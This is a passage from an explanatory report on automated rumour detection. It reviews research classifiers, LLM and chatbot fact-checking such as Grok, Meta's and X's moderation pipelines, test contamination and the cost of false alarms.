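| Dataset | Best of eight earlier classifiers | PSA | PSA with the first 10% of comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twitter15 | 42.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Twitter16 | 44.3% | 64.9% | 60.7% |
| PHEME | 43.4% | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The author's posts account for only part of the average gain of 14.18 percentage points. On Twitter15, the simple network was already 48.7% accurate before Wu and Hooi added PSA to it, so the author's posts account for about 13 of the 19 points.

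The method exploits the fact that, for most authors in Twitter15, all their posts have the same label. Some of this may reflect real differences in reliability between users. But the makers of Twitter15 and Twitter16 took some posts from verified media accounts to balance the classes, so a classifier that recognises a news agency's style may be able to label its posts without assessing any claim. Using different events for training and testing does not prevent this, because the same author can appear in both sets. The small gain on PHEME, which comes from a single source, fits this explanation.

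PSA can work within the first hour because an established account's earlier posts are available as soon as it posts something new. PSA helps little when the source is a new account or an eyewitness who seldom posts.

### Separating manner from topic

People use much the same words to question a report of a shooting and a report of a secret concert. *Learning Disentangled Latent Topics for Twitter Rumour Veracity Classification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Liakata and colleagues, 2021) introduces SAVED, which is designed to learn from how people discuss a rumour and ignore its topic.

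SAVED learns two short vectors for each tweet, ten numbers for manner and six for topic, and must be able to reconstruct the tweet's words from them. During training, a stance classifier is meant to distinguish support, denial, queries and comments using the manner vector, but to assign all four equal probability when given only the topic vector. A further penalty discourages the vectors from carrying the same information. The veracity classifier then represents each word by its links to the manner vector.

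In leave-one-event-out tests on PHEME's five largest events, SAVED had an accuracy of 52.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.434, compared with 49.2% and 0.396 for the 2018 network that learned detection, stance and veracity together. This is a small improvement, and always answering "true" would be right for about 51% of these rumours. Replacing the manner vector with the topic vector lowered SAVED's macro-F1 to 0.375, which gives some support to the idea behind the method.

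SAVED was poor at finding false rumours, with an F1 of 0.164. Its better score on unverified rumours, 0.531, is due in large part to Ferguson, where 266 of the 284 rumours were never settled. On the other four events, the F1 for unverified rumours was between 0.12 and 0.32. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues noticed that the false rumours SAVED missed were often vague or made several claims at once. Replies to such a post may support one part and deny another. VROC, an earlier model that appears to rely less on replies, had an F1 of 0.504 for false rumours in the same comparison.

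A classifier that depends on how people respond to a rumour has little data in the first minutes. In the Charlie Hebdo threads, the rumours that SAVED classified correctly had 14.8 replies on average, compared with 12.2 for those it misclassified, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Penalising features that identify the event

EANN, a method from 2018 for posts with pictures, tries to remove clues such as Paul Walker's name during training. A feature extractor turns the text and picture into numbers. From these, a detector predicts whether the post is fake, and an event discriminator guesses which event it concerns. The extractor's training minimises

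L = L_d − λL_e

where L_d is the detector's error, L_e is the discriminator's error, and λ sets how much hiding the event matters. The designers set λ to 1. The minus sign means that the extractor does better when the discriminator does worse, while the discriminator keeps trying to improve.

Suppose the training data cover ten events of equal size. Features that contain the events' names might give L_d = 0.20 and L_e = 0.10, for a total of 0.10. More general features might raise L_d to 0.40 but leave the discriminator guessing, with L_e = ln 10, or about 2.30, for a total of −1.90. Training therefore favours the general features even though they fit the training labels less well.

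On tweets about events absent from the training data, EANN was 71.5% accurate with the discriminator and 64.8% without it. On Weibo, again with new events, the figures were 82.7% and 79.5%. Guessing would be right about half the time on Weibo, where the two classes are almost equal in size.

EANN needs only the post itself, so it can classify a rumour before anyone has replied. However, its training data must include both true and false posts about each event. In Twitter15, an event usually has a single label, so any feature that helps predict the label also narrows down the event. The extractor therefore cannot remove all information about the event without also losing the information that predicts the label. Even when the extractor removes information about the training events, the remaining features may not work on a new event, which may differ from all of them.

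### Experts for different subjects

Another approach keeps the differences between subjects and tries to use them. A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets the weight of each expert's output. If the gate gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a post about health, softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model combines the outputs in those proportions before it classifies the post.

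In *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks*, Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 8,000 Persian posts from X. The posts cover ten events in seven subject areas, such as politics, health and the economy. The model has seven experts and also uses the number of reposts, the author's follower count and the date the account was created.

The model's F1 was 79.86% when the training and test data covered the same events. When the researchers held back from training all 449 posts about one event, the murder of Babak Khorramdin, F1 fell to 66.84%. An older mixture-of-experts model, MDFEND, scored 64.10% on that event, and both models had an accuracy of about 69.6%. One event is a narrow test, but the result suggests that the experts had learned about particular stories as well as subjects.

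The gate needs the subject of a post, which is usually obvious straight away. Repost counts are more of a problem because, if the training counts date from long after publication, a ten-minute-old rumour will look unlike any in the training data.

### A few labelled examples from the new event

Researchers can adapt a classifier to a new event by training it on a few labelled posts from that event, an approach called few-shot learning. Kochkina and colleagues tried this with their COVID-19 threads. They trained classifiers on Twitter15, Twitter16 and the PHEME rumours, then added either one or three labelled threads for each COVID-19 claim. The table shows accuracy on the remaining threads.

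| Classifier | No COVID-19 threads | One per claim | Three per claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 3% | 58% | 60% |
| BERT with further pretraining on COVID-19 tweets | 8% | 55% | 62% |
| BiGCN | 20% | 51% | 52% |
| Recursive network on reply trees | 27% | 49% | 50% |
| SAVED | 25% | 29% | 40% |

Much of this large improvement probably comes from learning to avoid "unverified" and "non-rumour", the two labels that the COVID-19 data lack. With three threads per claim, BERT identified 98% of the false threads but only 16% of the true ones. Labelling every thread "false" would be correct for about 60% of the whole dataset, so the best result in the table, 62%, is not clearly better.

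Kochkina and colleagues also point out that the examples concern the same claims as the test threads, so a classifier may memorise the facts. Three threads for each of 62 claims make 186 labelled threads. Someone has to know whether a claim is true before labelling its threads, and by then the platform could attach that verdict to every post that repeats the claim.

Few-shot learning is more practical for telling rumours from non-rumours, because a journalist can label a claim "unconfirmed" within minutes. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) introduces a method designed to adapt to a new event from a few labelled posts, which EANN was not built to do. But even a small set of examples takes time to assemble, and the rumour spreads in the meantime.

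### Wording, recall and search

An LLM can classify a post by following a written instruction, called a prompt. It may base its answer on the post's wording, facts it learned in training, or pages it finds with a search tool.

Suppose a post claims that the bridge on Mill Street collapsed this morning. From the wording, a large language model can tell only that the post names no source. Recalling its training data works well for old claims, such as the claim that 5G causes the coronavirus. For the new rumour, the model might recall the bridge's age and location, but not what happened there this morning.

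A search could find a police statement that settles the matter, but in the first half hour it may return only posts that repeat the rumour. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a witness is three times as likely to report a collapse if one happened as if one didn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, and a second independent report raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If ten posts all repeat one witness's report, the chance is still 43%, but a system that counted them as ten independent reports would put it above 99.9%.

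*RealFactBench* (2025) found that the LLMs it tested generally did well on claims about static facts and worse on claims about events, which its researchers attribute to a shortage of event data in training. On event claims, the answers of two older models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen-Plus, had correlations of −0.08 and −0.03 with the truth, about the same as guessing. Such models also left many event claims undecided, which counts against them in a test where the answer is known but may be the right response to an unconfirmed rumour.

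### Two LLMs with opposite errors

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* shows how much the choice of LLM can matter. The researchers used basic prompts to ask DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus to tell rumours from non-rumours in PHEME. The table shows the share of each class that each model labelled correctly.

| Event | DeepSeek-V3, rumours | DeepSeek-V3, non-rumours | Qwen-Plus, rumours | Qwen-Plus, non-rumours |
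|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Charlie Hebdo | 15.54% | 83.20% | 92.3% | 21.8% |
| Ferguson | 41.55% | 89.76% | 88.7% | 34.5% |
| Germanwings crash | 23.11% | 91.77% | 94.1% | 19.2% |
| Ottawa shooting | 16.81% | 87.62% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Sydney siege | 33.14% | 78.25% | 86.9% | 31.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 missed most rumours, while Qwen-Plus wrongly labelled most non-rumours as rumours. Averaged over both classes and all five events, DeepSeek-V3 was right 56% of the time and Qwen-Plus 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two models were therefore about equally bad at telling rumours from non-rumours and differed mainly in how often they labelled a post a rumour. On the Charlie Hebdo posts, DeepSeek-V3 gave that label to 16% of the rumours and 17% of the non-rumours, which is no better than guessing.

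In one exchange in the study, an LLM gave the correct death toll when asked about the Charlie Hebdo attack, in which gunmen killed 12 people, but didn't use it to check a claim. It was then given a tweet reporting ten dead, an early figure that turned out to be wrong, and answered that the tweet was not a rumour because the attack had really happened.

The low scores may also reflect a reading of "rumour" as a false claim, since 193 of the 458 Charlie Hebdo rumours later proved true. An LLM trained on later reports might reasonably classify posts making those claims as non-rumours. A fairer test would define the term in the prompt and give the time of the post. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so these figures don't show what newer models can do.

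### Using an LLM's scores in a graph

The same study uses the LLM to add links to the reply tree that a graph network takes as input, not to make the final decision.

The LLM first lists the factual claims in the source post, compares them with its stored knowledge, and gives the post an initial probability of being a rumour. It then reads every chain of posts from the source to a reply and revises the probability for each chain. In one non-rumour thread about the Germanwings crash, the probability fell as the chain grew reply by reply.

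The program then adds an artificial node labelled "is Rumor" to the tree. It links a reply to this node if the probability for that reply's chain exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose using labelled threads. If fewer than 20% of the replies pass, the program links those with the highest probabilities until it reaches 20%, which would be two replies in a thread of ten. The graph network then predicts whether the source post should also have a link to the node. If so, the program labels the thread a rumour.

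Because the graph network learns from labelled threads how much weight to give these links, it can partly correct an LLM that is too cautious or too suspicious. On PHEME, BiGCN alone was 82.4% accurate. Averaging its probability with DeepSeek-V3's raised this to 83.0%, and adding the artificial node raised it to 84.2%. With Qwen-Plus, the result was 83.3%. The LLM prompts here were much more detailed than those in the basic test.

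The gains are small, and threads about the same event could appear in both the training and test data. The test therefore does not show whether the method helps with a new event, for which the threshold and the graph network would both have to rely on threads about older events.

### Why old events can flatter an LLM

Researchers call it test contamination when a model's training text includes information about the test cases. The training text of an LLM from the 2020s probably includes accounts of how the events of 2014 and 2015 ended, because news archives, encyclopaedias and fact-checking websites all describe them. It may even include the test posts and their labels.

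Suppose an LLM has memorised the outcomes of 60% of the rumours in a test and picks "true" or "false" at random for the rest. It will be right on about 80% of the test (60% from memory and 20% by chance), but on only about 50% of rumours that began after its training ended. An event-separated split does not solve this problem, because it keeps the test events out of the examples used to fit the classifier but not out of the LLM's earlier training text.

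*LiveFact* (2026) is a benchmark designed to avoid contamination. It adds recent news every month and provides evidence as it stood at different times. *LiveFact* criticises older datasets for offering a "God-view" in which all the relevant evidence is already there. Evidence from different dates also lets researchers test whether a model changes its answer for good reasons as more information comes out.

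Recently published claims are not always new. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after six LLMs had finished training and still found signs of contamination in some of them. Many of these claims concerned historical events or established policies, so a model could judge them using what it had learned in training. A dataset of this month's rumours can have the same flaw if half of them are old stories recirculating.

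A drop in accuracy on later events is also an imperfect measure of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) turned dated news items from Wikipedia into multiple-choice questions about events before and after each model's training cutoff. The table shows how accuracy changed after the cutoff, in percentage points. For the last column, another LLM reworded the questions but not the answer options.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded questions |
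|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |

GPT-4 did slightly worse on later events with the original wording, but better on them with the reworded questions. Since the result depends partly on the wording, the absence of a drop does not prove that a test is free of material the model saw in training. All three models are old and the test was not about rumours, so the sizes of these drops should not be assumed to apply to current systems.

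### Chatbots that search

People already commonly use chatbots with search to check posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Grok typically replies within seconds, far sooner than any system that waits for people to agree.

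Their test of accuracy was much smaller. *Fact-check?* reports that three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so this difference is too small to distinguish Grok-3 from another fact-checker. Because the professionals disagreed almost as often as Grok-3 did, either the posts were hard to judge or the rating categories left room for interpretation, and Grok-3 was not necessarily wrong on the 42% of verdicts where it disagreed.

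*Fact-check?* sampled 600 of Grok's answers from January and February 2026, divided equally among "true", "false" and mixed verdicts, and had Perplexity's search-based model Sonar judge the same posts. Where Sonar could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two systems therefore disagreed on roughly one in five or six of these verdicts, and at least one of them must have been wrong each time. Grok's error rate could be higher than that, because both systems may have relied on the same mistaken page, or lower, because Sonar may have been the one that was wrong.

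Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Without a source or link, readers cannot tell whether Grok found several independent reports or many copies of one.

These studies cover all kinds of posts, most of which may have had plenty of earlier coverage. The claims in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also had plenty of earlier coverage. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They were also less likely than search engines to pass the falsehoods on uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging evidence about chatbots in the summer of 2026, but the testers could only ask about narratives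 they already knew were false. A chatbot has less chance of finding a correction when a rumour is in its first hour.

Chatbots can get a claim wrong even after fact-checkers have published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. In those cases, evidence was available, but the models either did not find it or did not use it properly.

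### Grok in two wars

War tests a chatbot's ability to judge new claims because it produces many that few people can check on the spot. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined how Grok handled the conflict of June 2025. People were sharing old pictures from other wars and AI-generated footage of strikes that had not happened. A chatbot that searches for text about such a video may find only posts that describe it as real. Tracing an old picture requires searching for earlier copies of it, and identifying AI-generated footage may require inspecting it closely.

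The 2026 war in Iran produced better evidence on what happens when human fact-checks exist. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, between August 2025 and August 2026. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the conflict, from 28 February to 8 April. Grok's accuracy was mixed. Some of its answers were right and cited Factnameh or other professional fact-checkers, which brought their work to users who might not have looked for it.

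This sample cannot provide a general error rate for Grok, because it includes only replies that mentioned Factnameh. It leaves out replies about claims that no fact-checker had yet checked, and those claims are the hardest for a system that depends on search. To measure how well Grok handles them, researchers would have to ask it about each claim within minutes of the claim appearing, save the pages it found, and score the answer once the facts were known. They would also have to count "unverified" as correct if nobody could have known the truth at the time.

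Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict about fast-moving news or images of conflict, although it notes research suggesting that Grok is right more often than wrong across many posts. The advice is consistent with the research because a chatbot can be accurate overall but unreliable on breaking news. Suppose it is 83% accurate on ordinary claims and 50% accurate on breaking news, and one question in ten concerns breaking news. Its overall accuracy is then about 80%, which would give users too much confidence in its answer about an attack that happened an hour ago.

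## What happens when rumour detectors are used on live platforms?

Rumours are a small share of all posts on a live platform, so a detector that does well in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are rumours, and a detector catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990,000 posts, it flags 108,000 posts in total, of which 9,000 are rumours. On a test set with equal numbers of rumours and other posts, 90% of the posts flagged by the same detector would be rumours.

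| Share of non-rumours wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 99,000 | 108,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 18,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 90.1% |

If each flag took five minutes to check, reviewers would need 9,000 hours for the flags in the top row and about 830 hours for those in the bottom row. Catching more rumours would hardly improve precision. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 9.2% of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every rumour.

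### Tests with more ordinary posts

*Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (Cui and Jia, 2025) treats rumours as anomalies, rare items among many normal ones. The researchers collected about 210,000 popular threads from Weibo and 205,000 from Twitter to use alongside the standard datasets. They did not label these threads but assumed that all were non-rumours, partly because 82% of the Weibo threads were about subjects such as sport and personal life, and partly because platforms delete many rumours. Of the 500 most recent rumours on Weibo's debunking service, only 84 still had their source post online.

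The AD-GSCL model uses contrastive training, as RumorGuard does. Training makes the vectors of rumour threads with the same label more alike and moves them away from those of non-rumours. The model learns what ordinary threads look like by matching each source post with its own replies, rather than by making non-rumours resemble one another, because non-rumours can be as unrelated as a football result and a holiday photo.

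To make the test less balanced, Cui and Jia added about 6,300 of the unlabelled Weibo threads to the test posts from Weibo16 and DRWeibo, another Chinese dataset. AD-GSCL reached a macro-F1 of 96.0% on Weibo16 and 92.1% on DRWeibo, compared with 93.6% and 87.1% for the best earlier models.

The test is still easier than real use. If a fifth of Weibo16 were used for testing, about 6% of the test posts would be rumours, several times the 1% in the example above. The added threads date from 2022 and 2023, whereas Weibo16 came out in 2016. AD-GSCL had trained on other threads from the newer collection, all labelled as non-rumours, so it could have learned to recognise the period. Most of the added threads also concern everyday life, while two-thirds of the Weibo16 rumours are about news. A live system must distinguish an unconfirmed report of a shooting from a confirmed one, which is harder.

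In the balanced test on Weibo16, one version of AD-GSCL found 97.1% of the rumours and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the other posts. If it performed equally well on a stream where 1% of posts were rumours, about a quarter of its flags would be right. The paper does not give the share of flags that were right in the unbalanced test.

### Election rumours on Truth Social

Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, applied a detector to nearly 15 million posts from Truth Social, the network owned by Donald Trump's media company. They gathered the posts between September and December 2024, around the US presidential election. They counted a post as a rumour only if it contradicted the facts on one of five subjects listed by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, such as mail-in ballot fraud or votes cast in dead people's names. The system therefore tracks known false claims rather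 than new, unverified ones.

Two lightweight filters screen posts first. One is a RoBERTa model that Casanova and Alvarez fine-tuned on 5,000 rumours and 5,000 other posts. The LLM GPT-4o mini generated all of these in imitation of real posts that people had labelled. The fine-tuned model did not generalise well, but it recognised the typical language of election rumours. The other filter searches for hundreds of keywords to catch rumours that RoBERTa misses.

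GPT-4o mini is then given each remaining post with the list of known rumours and asked whether the post is one of them. To remove posts that are merely vague or suspicious about elections, a second prompt is used to check whether the model is certain that the post matches at least one description on the list.

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collected | 14,871,193 | 100% |
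| Sent to GPT-4o mini | about 1.01 million | 6.8% |
| Flagged as rumours | 98,715 | 0.66% |
| Flagged correctly, estimated from a sample | about 88,000 | 0.59% |

Casanova and Alvarez report that the filters cut calls to the LLM by over 93% compared with sending it every post. The cost would fall by somewhat less, because RoBERTa also has to process all 15 million posts.

A trained annotator checked 250 flagged posts and 250 unflagged ones. The annotator agreed with 223 of the flags (89.2%) and found no rumours among the unflagged posts, so overall accuracy was 94.6%. Many of the 27 wrong flags were borderline cases. One post said that an official knew his election system was "wide open", which the annotator took as speculation rather than a specific false claim.

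The paper calls the 27 errors a false positive rate of 10.8%, but that figure is the share of flags that were wrong. Wrongly flagging 10.8% of all non-rumours would have produced about 1.6 million false alarms. The sample implies about 10,700, or 0.07% of non-rumours. Because this rate was so low, nine in ten flags could be correct even though rumours were so rare.

The reported recall of 100% is much less certain. Finding no rumours in 250 unflagged posts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 1.2% of all unflagged posts being rumours. Among 14.8 million unflagged posts, that would be some 177,000 missed rumours, twice as many as the system found, so recall could be as low as a third. Checking a much larger sample of unflagged posts would give a more precise estimate.

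Casanova and Alvarez did not compare their system with earlier LLM-based or propagation-based detectors. They argue that those detectors were built for Twitter-style data with full reply trees, and would have to be redesigned for Truth Social to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable, but we still don't know whether a simpler method would have done as well. They also suggest using the system to warn other platforms early of a surge in a particular rumour. But they labelled the posts after collecting them, so the study does not show how quickly the system would have raised an alarm.

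### TweetCred and the PHEME project

TweetCred was one of the first detectors that ordinary users could try. It was a browser extension that put a credibility score from 1 to 7 beside each tweet. Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2014) trained it on tweets about six events of 2013, including the Boston Marathon bombing and Typhoon Haiyan. It used 45 features, all taken from a single tweet and its author's profile. Over three months, 1,127 people installed it, and it scored about 5.4 million tweets. It displayed 80% of the scores within six seconds.

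The scores were based on whether crowd workers found each training tweet informative and, if so, credible, not on whether it was true. The researchers ranked informative but "definitely incredible" tweets above tweets with no information, so an implausible claim about the typhoon could score higher than a prayer for its victims.

Gupta and colleagues report that 63% of users agreed with TweetCred's scores or differed from them by one or two points. This is weak evidence that TweetCred worked, because two scores picked at random on its seven-point scale, with every value equally likely, would be within two points of each other 59% of the time. The comparison is rough, since real scores are not spread evenly.

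The PHEME project began in 2014, when universities and companies set out to build a system to assess claims in real time for journalists and in healthcare. It had €4.3 million of funding, most of it from the European Union. Newspapers called it a lie detector for social media. The project's most lasting contribution has been its dataset.

### Facebook's queue for fact-checkers

Facebook used predictions on a far larger scale, but mainly to choose which posts fact-checkers should review. According to Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), a classifier estimated how likely fact-checkers were to rate a post false. Its signals included reports from users, comments expressing disbelief, and whether the page sharing the post had often spread false news. Facebook sent high-scoring posts to independent fact-checkers and showed those they rated false lower in people's feeds. In *Responding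 to The Guardian* (2018), the company described machine learning as the main way it found potentially false news for fact-checkers.

A user's report did not trigger a check by itself, because people also report posts they merely disagree with. The classifier had to combine reports with other evidence. Facebook did not say in its account how often the predictions were right, how many false posts the classifier missed, or how long posts waited in the queue.

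Facebook's way of training the classifier would have made some of these figures hard to obtain. The classifier learned from posts that fact-checkers had reviewed, and its own predictions helped determine which posts they reviewed. If it missed a type of rumour, fact-checkers would give verdicts on few examples of that type, and the next version would have little chance to learn from the mistake. Sending fact-checkers a small random sample of the posts it scored low would reveal such gaps.

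Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reports that showing an article lower in the feed after a verdict reduced its future views by over 80% on average. The share of all views this prevents depends on when the verdict arrives. If an article would get 60% of its views before the verdict, cutting the rest by 80% prevents 32% of the total.

Fact-checking organisations also use their own software. Full Fact has developed tools that pick out checkable claims and find repetitions of claims it has already checked. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, has a tool that transcribes radio broadcasts so that its staff can search them for claims. A wrong suggestion from such a tool wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time but doesn't affect the person who made the claim.

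### Meta after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. It kept the programme in other countries. Software still looks for likely misinformation there, using signals such as comments that express disbelief, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (updated April 2025). Meta may temporarily show a post lower in the feed based on a prediction, before any fact-checker has read it.

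In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company announced that its US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US saw one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about 0.036 published notes per contributor. The totals also do not show whether notes reach the most misleading posts in time, or at all.

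*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of these posts on Instagram and 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and that notes now appear on twice as many US posts a day as fact-checks once did. The low Instagram figure and Meta's count can both be correct, because volunteers may choose different posts from professionals. But the comparison is good evidence that notes have not replaced the fact-checks that Meta ended.

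### AI-written notes on X

X has automated more of the work that comes before a verdict. Since September 2025, it has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, while volunteers still rate the notes to decide which ones the public sees. The largest program, the Community Writer, comes from SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at SpaceXAI, describes how the program operated in June 2026.

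X assembles feeds of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether a claim is true. A classifier then uses the text, the author's history and the amount of engagement to predict which posts are likely to receive a note that raters find helpful. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After notes are submitted, another classifier tracks their ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

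In the largest feed, 682,889 posts over four weeks led to 946 publicly displayed notes.

| Stage in the largest feed | Posts |
|---|---:|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first classifier | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a note that X displayed | 946 |

The first classifier removed 83% of the posts, including about a quarter of those in the feed that deserved a note. Before this step, the feed contained 73.4% of all posts that eventually received a human-written note, and afterwards it contained 55.8%.

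Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, which suggests AI writers cover many posts that people would have missed. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes displayed each day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may have contributed.

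The program is often faster than people. It was first on 60% of the posts for which both it and another writer had proposed notes. But it depends on users to raise doubts, and the median post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed. Only a tenth of posts entered that feed within nine minutes of being published.

Studies from outside X disagree on whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. But people and AI programs write notes on different posts, and people spend much of their effort on notes about cryptocurrency spam. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

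Li and Bakker attribute this result largely to timing. AI writers received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes also collected more ratings, a median of 51 compared with 22, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. This comparison is better evidence about quality than either set of display rates. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a common problem in breaking news.

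Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as being accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study was published in 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes. AI notes also rely on human reporting. R Street Institute found that they often cited news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, AFP and Snopes, so AI writers have less to draw on when journalists have not yet established the facts.

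Indicator objects that a small group of bot operators now has great influence over which subjects and languages receive notes. X's researchers reply that people retain control because their ratings decide which notes appear. Those ratings are an important safeguard against bad notes, but volunteers can rate only what somebody has proposed. One company now runs the platform, the algorithm that scores notes and the program that writes most of the visible ones.

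### What a mistake costs

How accurate a detector has to be depends on what happens after a flag. If p is the probability that a claim is false, B is the benefit of acting on a false claim and C is the harm of acting on a true one, acting is better than doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

The values of B and C below are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Action | Benefit if the claim is false | Harm if the claim is true | Minimum probability |
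|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refer it to a person | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Label it "unverified" | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Reduce its reach | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Remove it | 60 | 240 | 80% |

Wrongly referring a post to a reviewer wastes the reviewer's time. Wrongly labelling a true report may make readers doubt it, but they can still read it. Reducing a post's reach is harder to challenge, because the author may never learn of it. Removing a post takes away both the claim and the discussion in which somebody might have confirmed it, and if the post is later restored, the danger it warned about may already have passed.

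These probabilities refer to false claims, whereas a rumour detector flags unverified ones. In the PHEME sample that Zubiaga and colleagues analysed, only 21% of the rumours proved false. If the same share applied to the million posts at the start of this section, then with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 90% of flagged posts would be rumours, but only about 19% would concern false claims. That would be enough for a referral in this example, but not for any of the stronger actions. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, fewer than 2% of flagged posts would concern false claims, and even referral would be hard to justify unless it also helped people to confirm true reports.

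Meta's published rules partly follow this logic. *Our approach to misinformation* reserves removal for limited cases, such as claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. Outside the United States, Meta labels most false claims or reduces their reach after a fact-checker has rated them. *Fact-Checked Misinformation* adds that the company removes unverifiable rumours if they contribute to a risk of imminent violence. Removing a false rumour does the most good in that situation, but removing a true warning also does the most harm.

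Reducing a post's reach before review is harder to assess. A wrong prediction does limited damage if reviewers check the post within an hour, but if they never check it, the mistake goes uncorrected. Meta's description gives neither the error rate nor how long these temporary reductions usually last.

Platforms also have to decide which other posts a verdict on one post should cover. Meta adds fact-checkers' labels to identical or nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. This rule prevents some labelling errors but misses many rumours. Casanova and Alvarez found that within an hour of a claim by Trump about Arizona's voter rolls, other Truth Social accounts with large followings had posted their own versions of it. Labelling only exact copies would have missed those posts.

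### Leaving uncertain cases to people

With selective prediction, a detector classifies a case only when its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a person. Kochkina and Liakata (2020) applied this idea to rumours in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty for Rumour Verification Models*. They estimated the uncertainty from both the model and ambiguous data, and showed that these estimates can be used to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong.

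One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to run it many times on the same thread while randomly switching off parts of the network. A prediction of "false" in 48 of 50 runs is fairly stable, but a thread with 27 predictions of "false" and 23 of "true" should go to a fact-checker. Kochkina and Liakata compared a simple rule, which rejects the most uncertain predictions, with a second classifier trained to recognise likely errors.

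For example, suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 rumours correctly. If it refers the 300 most uncertain cases to people, and would have labelled 165 of those correctly, it is right about 635 of the remaining 700. Its accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 80% to 91%, though the classifier itself has not changed. People then have to check the other 300 cases, and during a crisis they may not have time.

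The method also fails if the classifier is confidently wrong. A network that has learned to associate an actor's name with true stories may label a false story about that actor as true in all 50 runs. Uncertainty estimates therefore need testing on new events as much as the predictions do. As a second safeguard, a platform can refer some confident predictions at random to find out how often they are wrong.

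### Who decides what counts as a rumour

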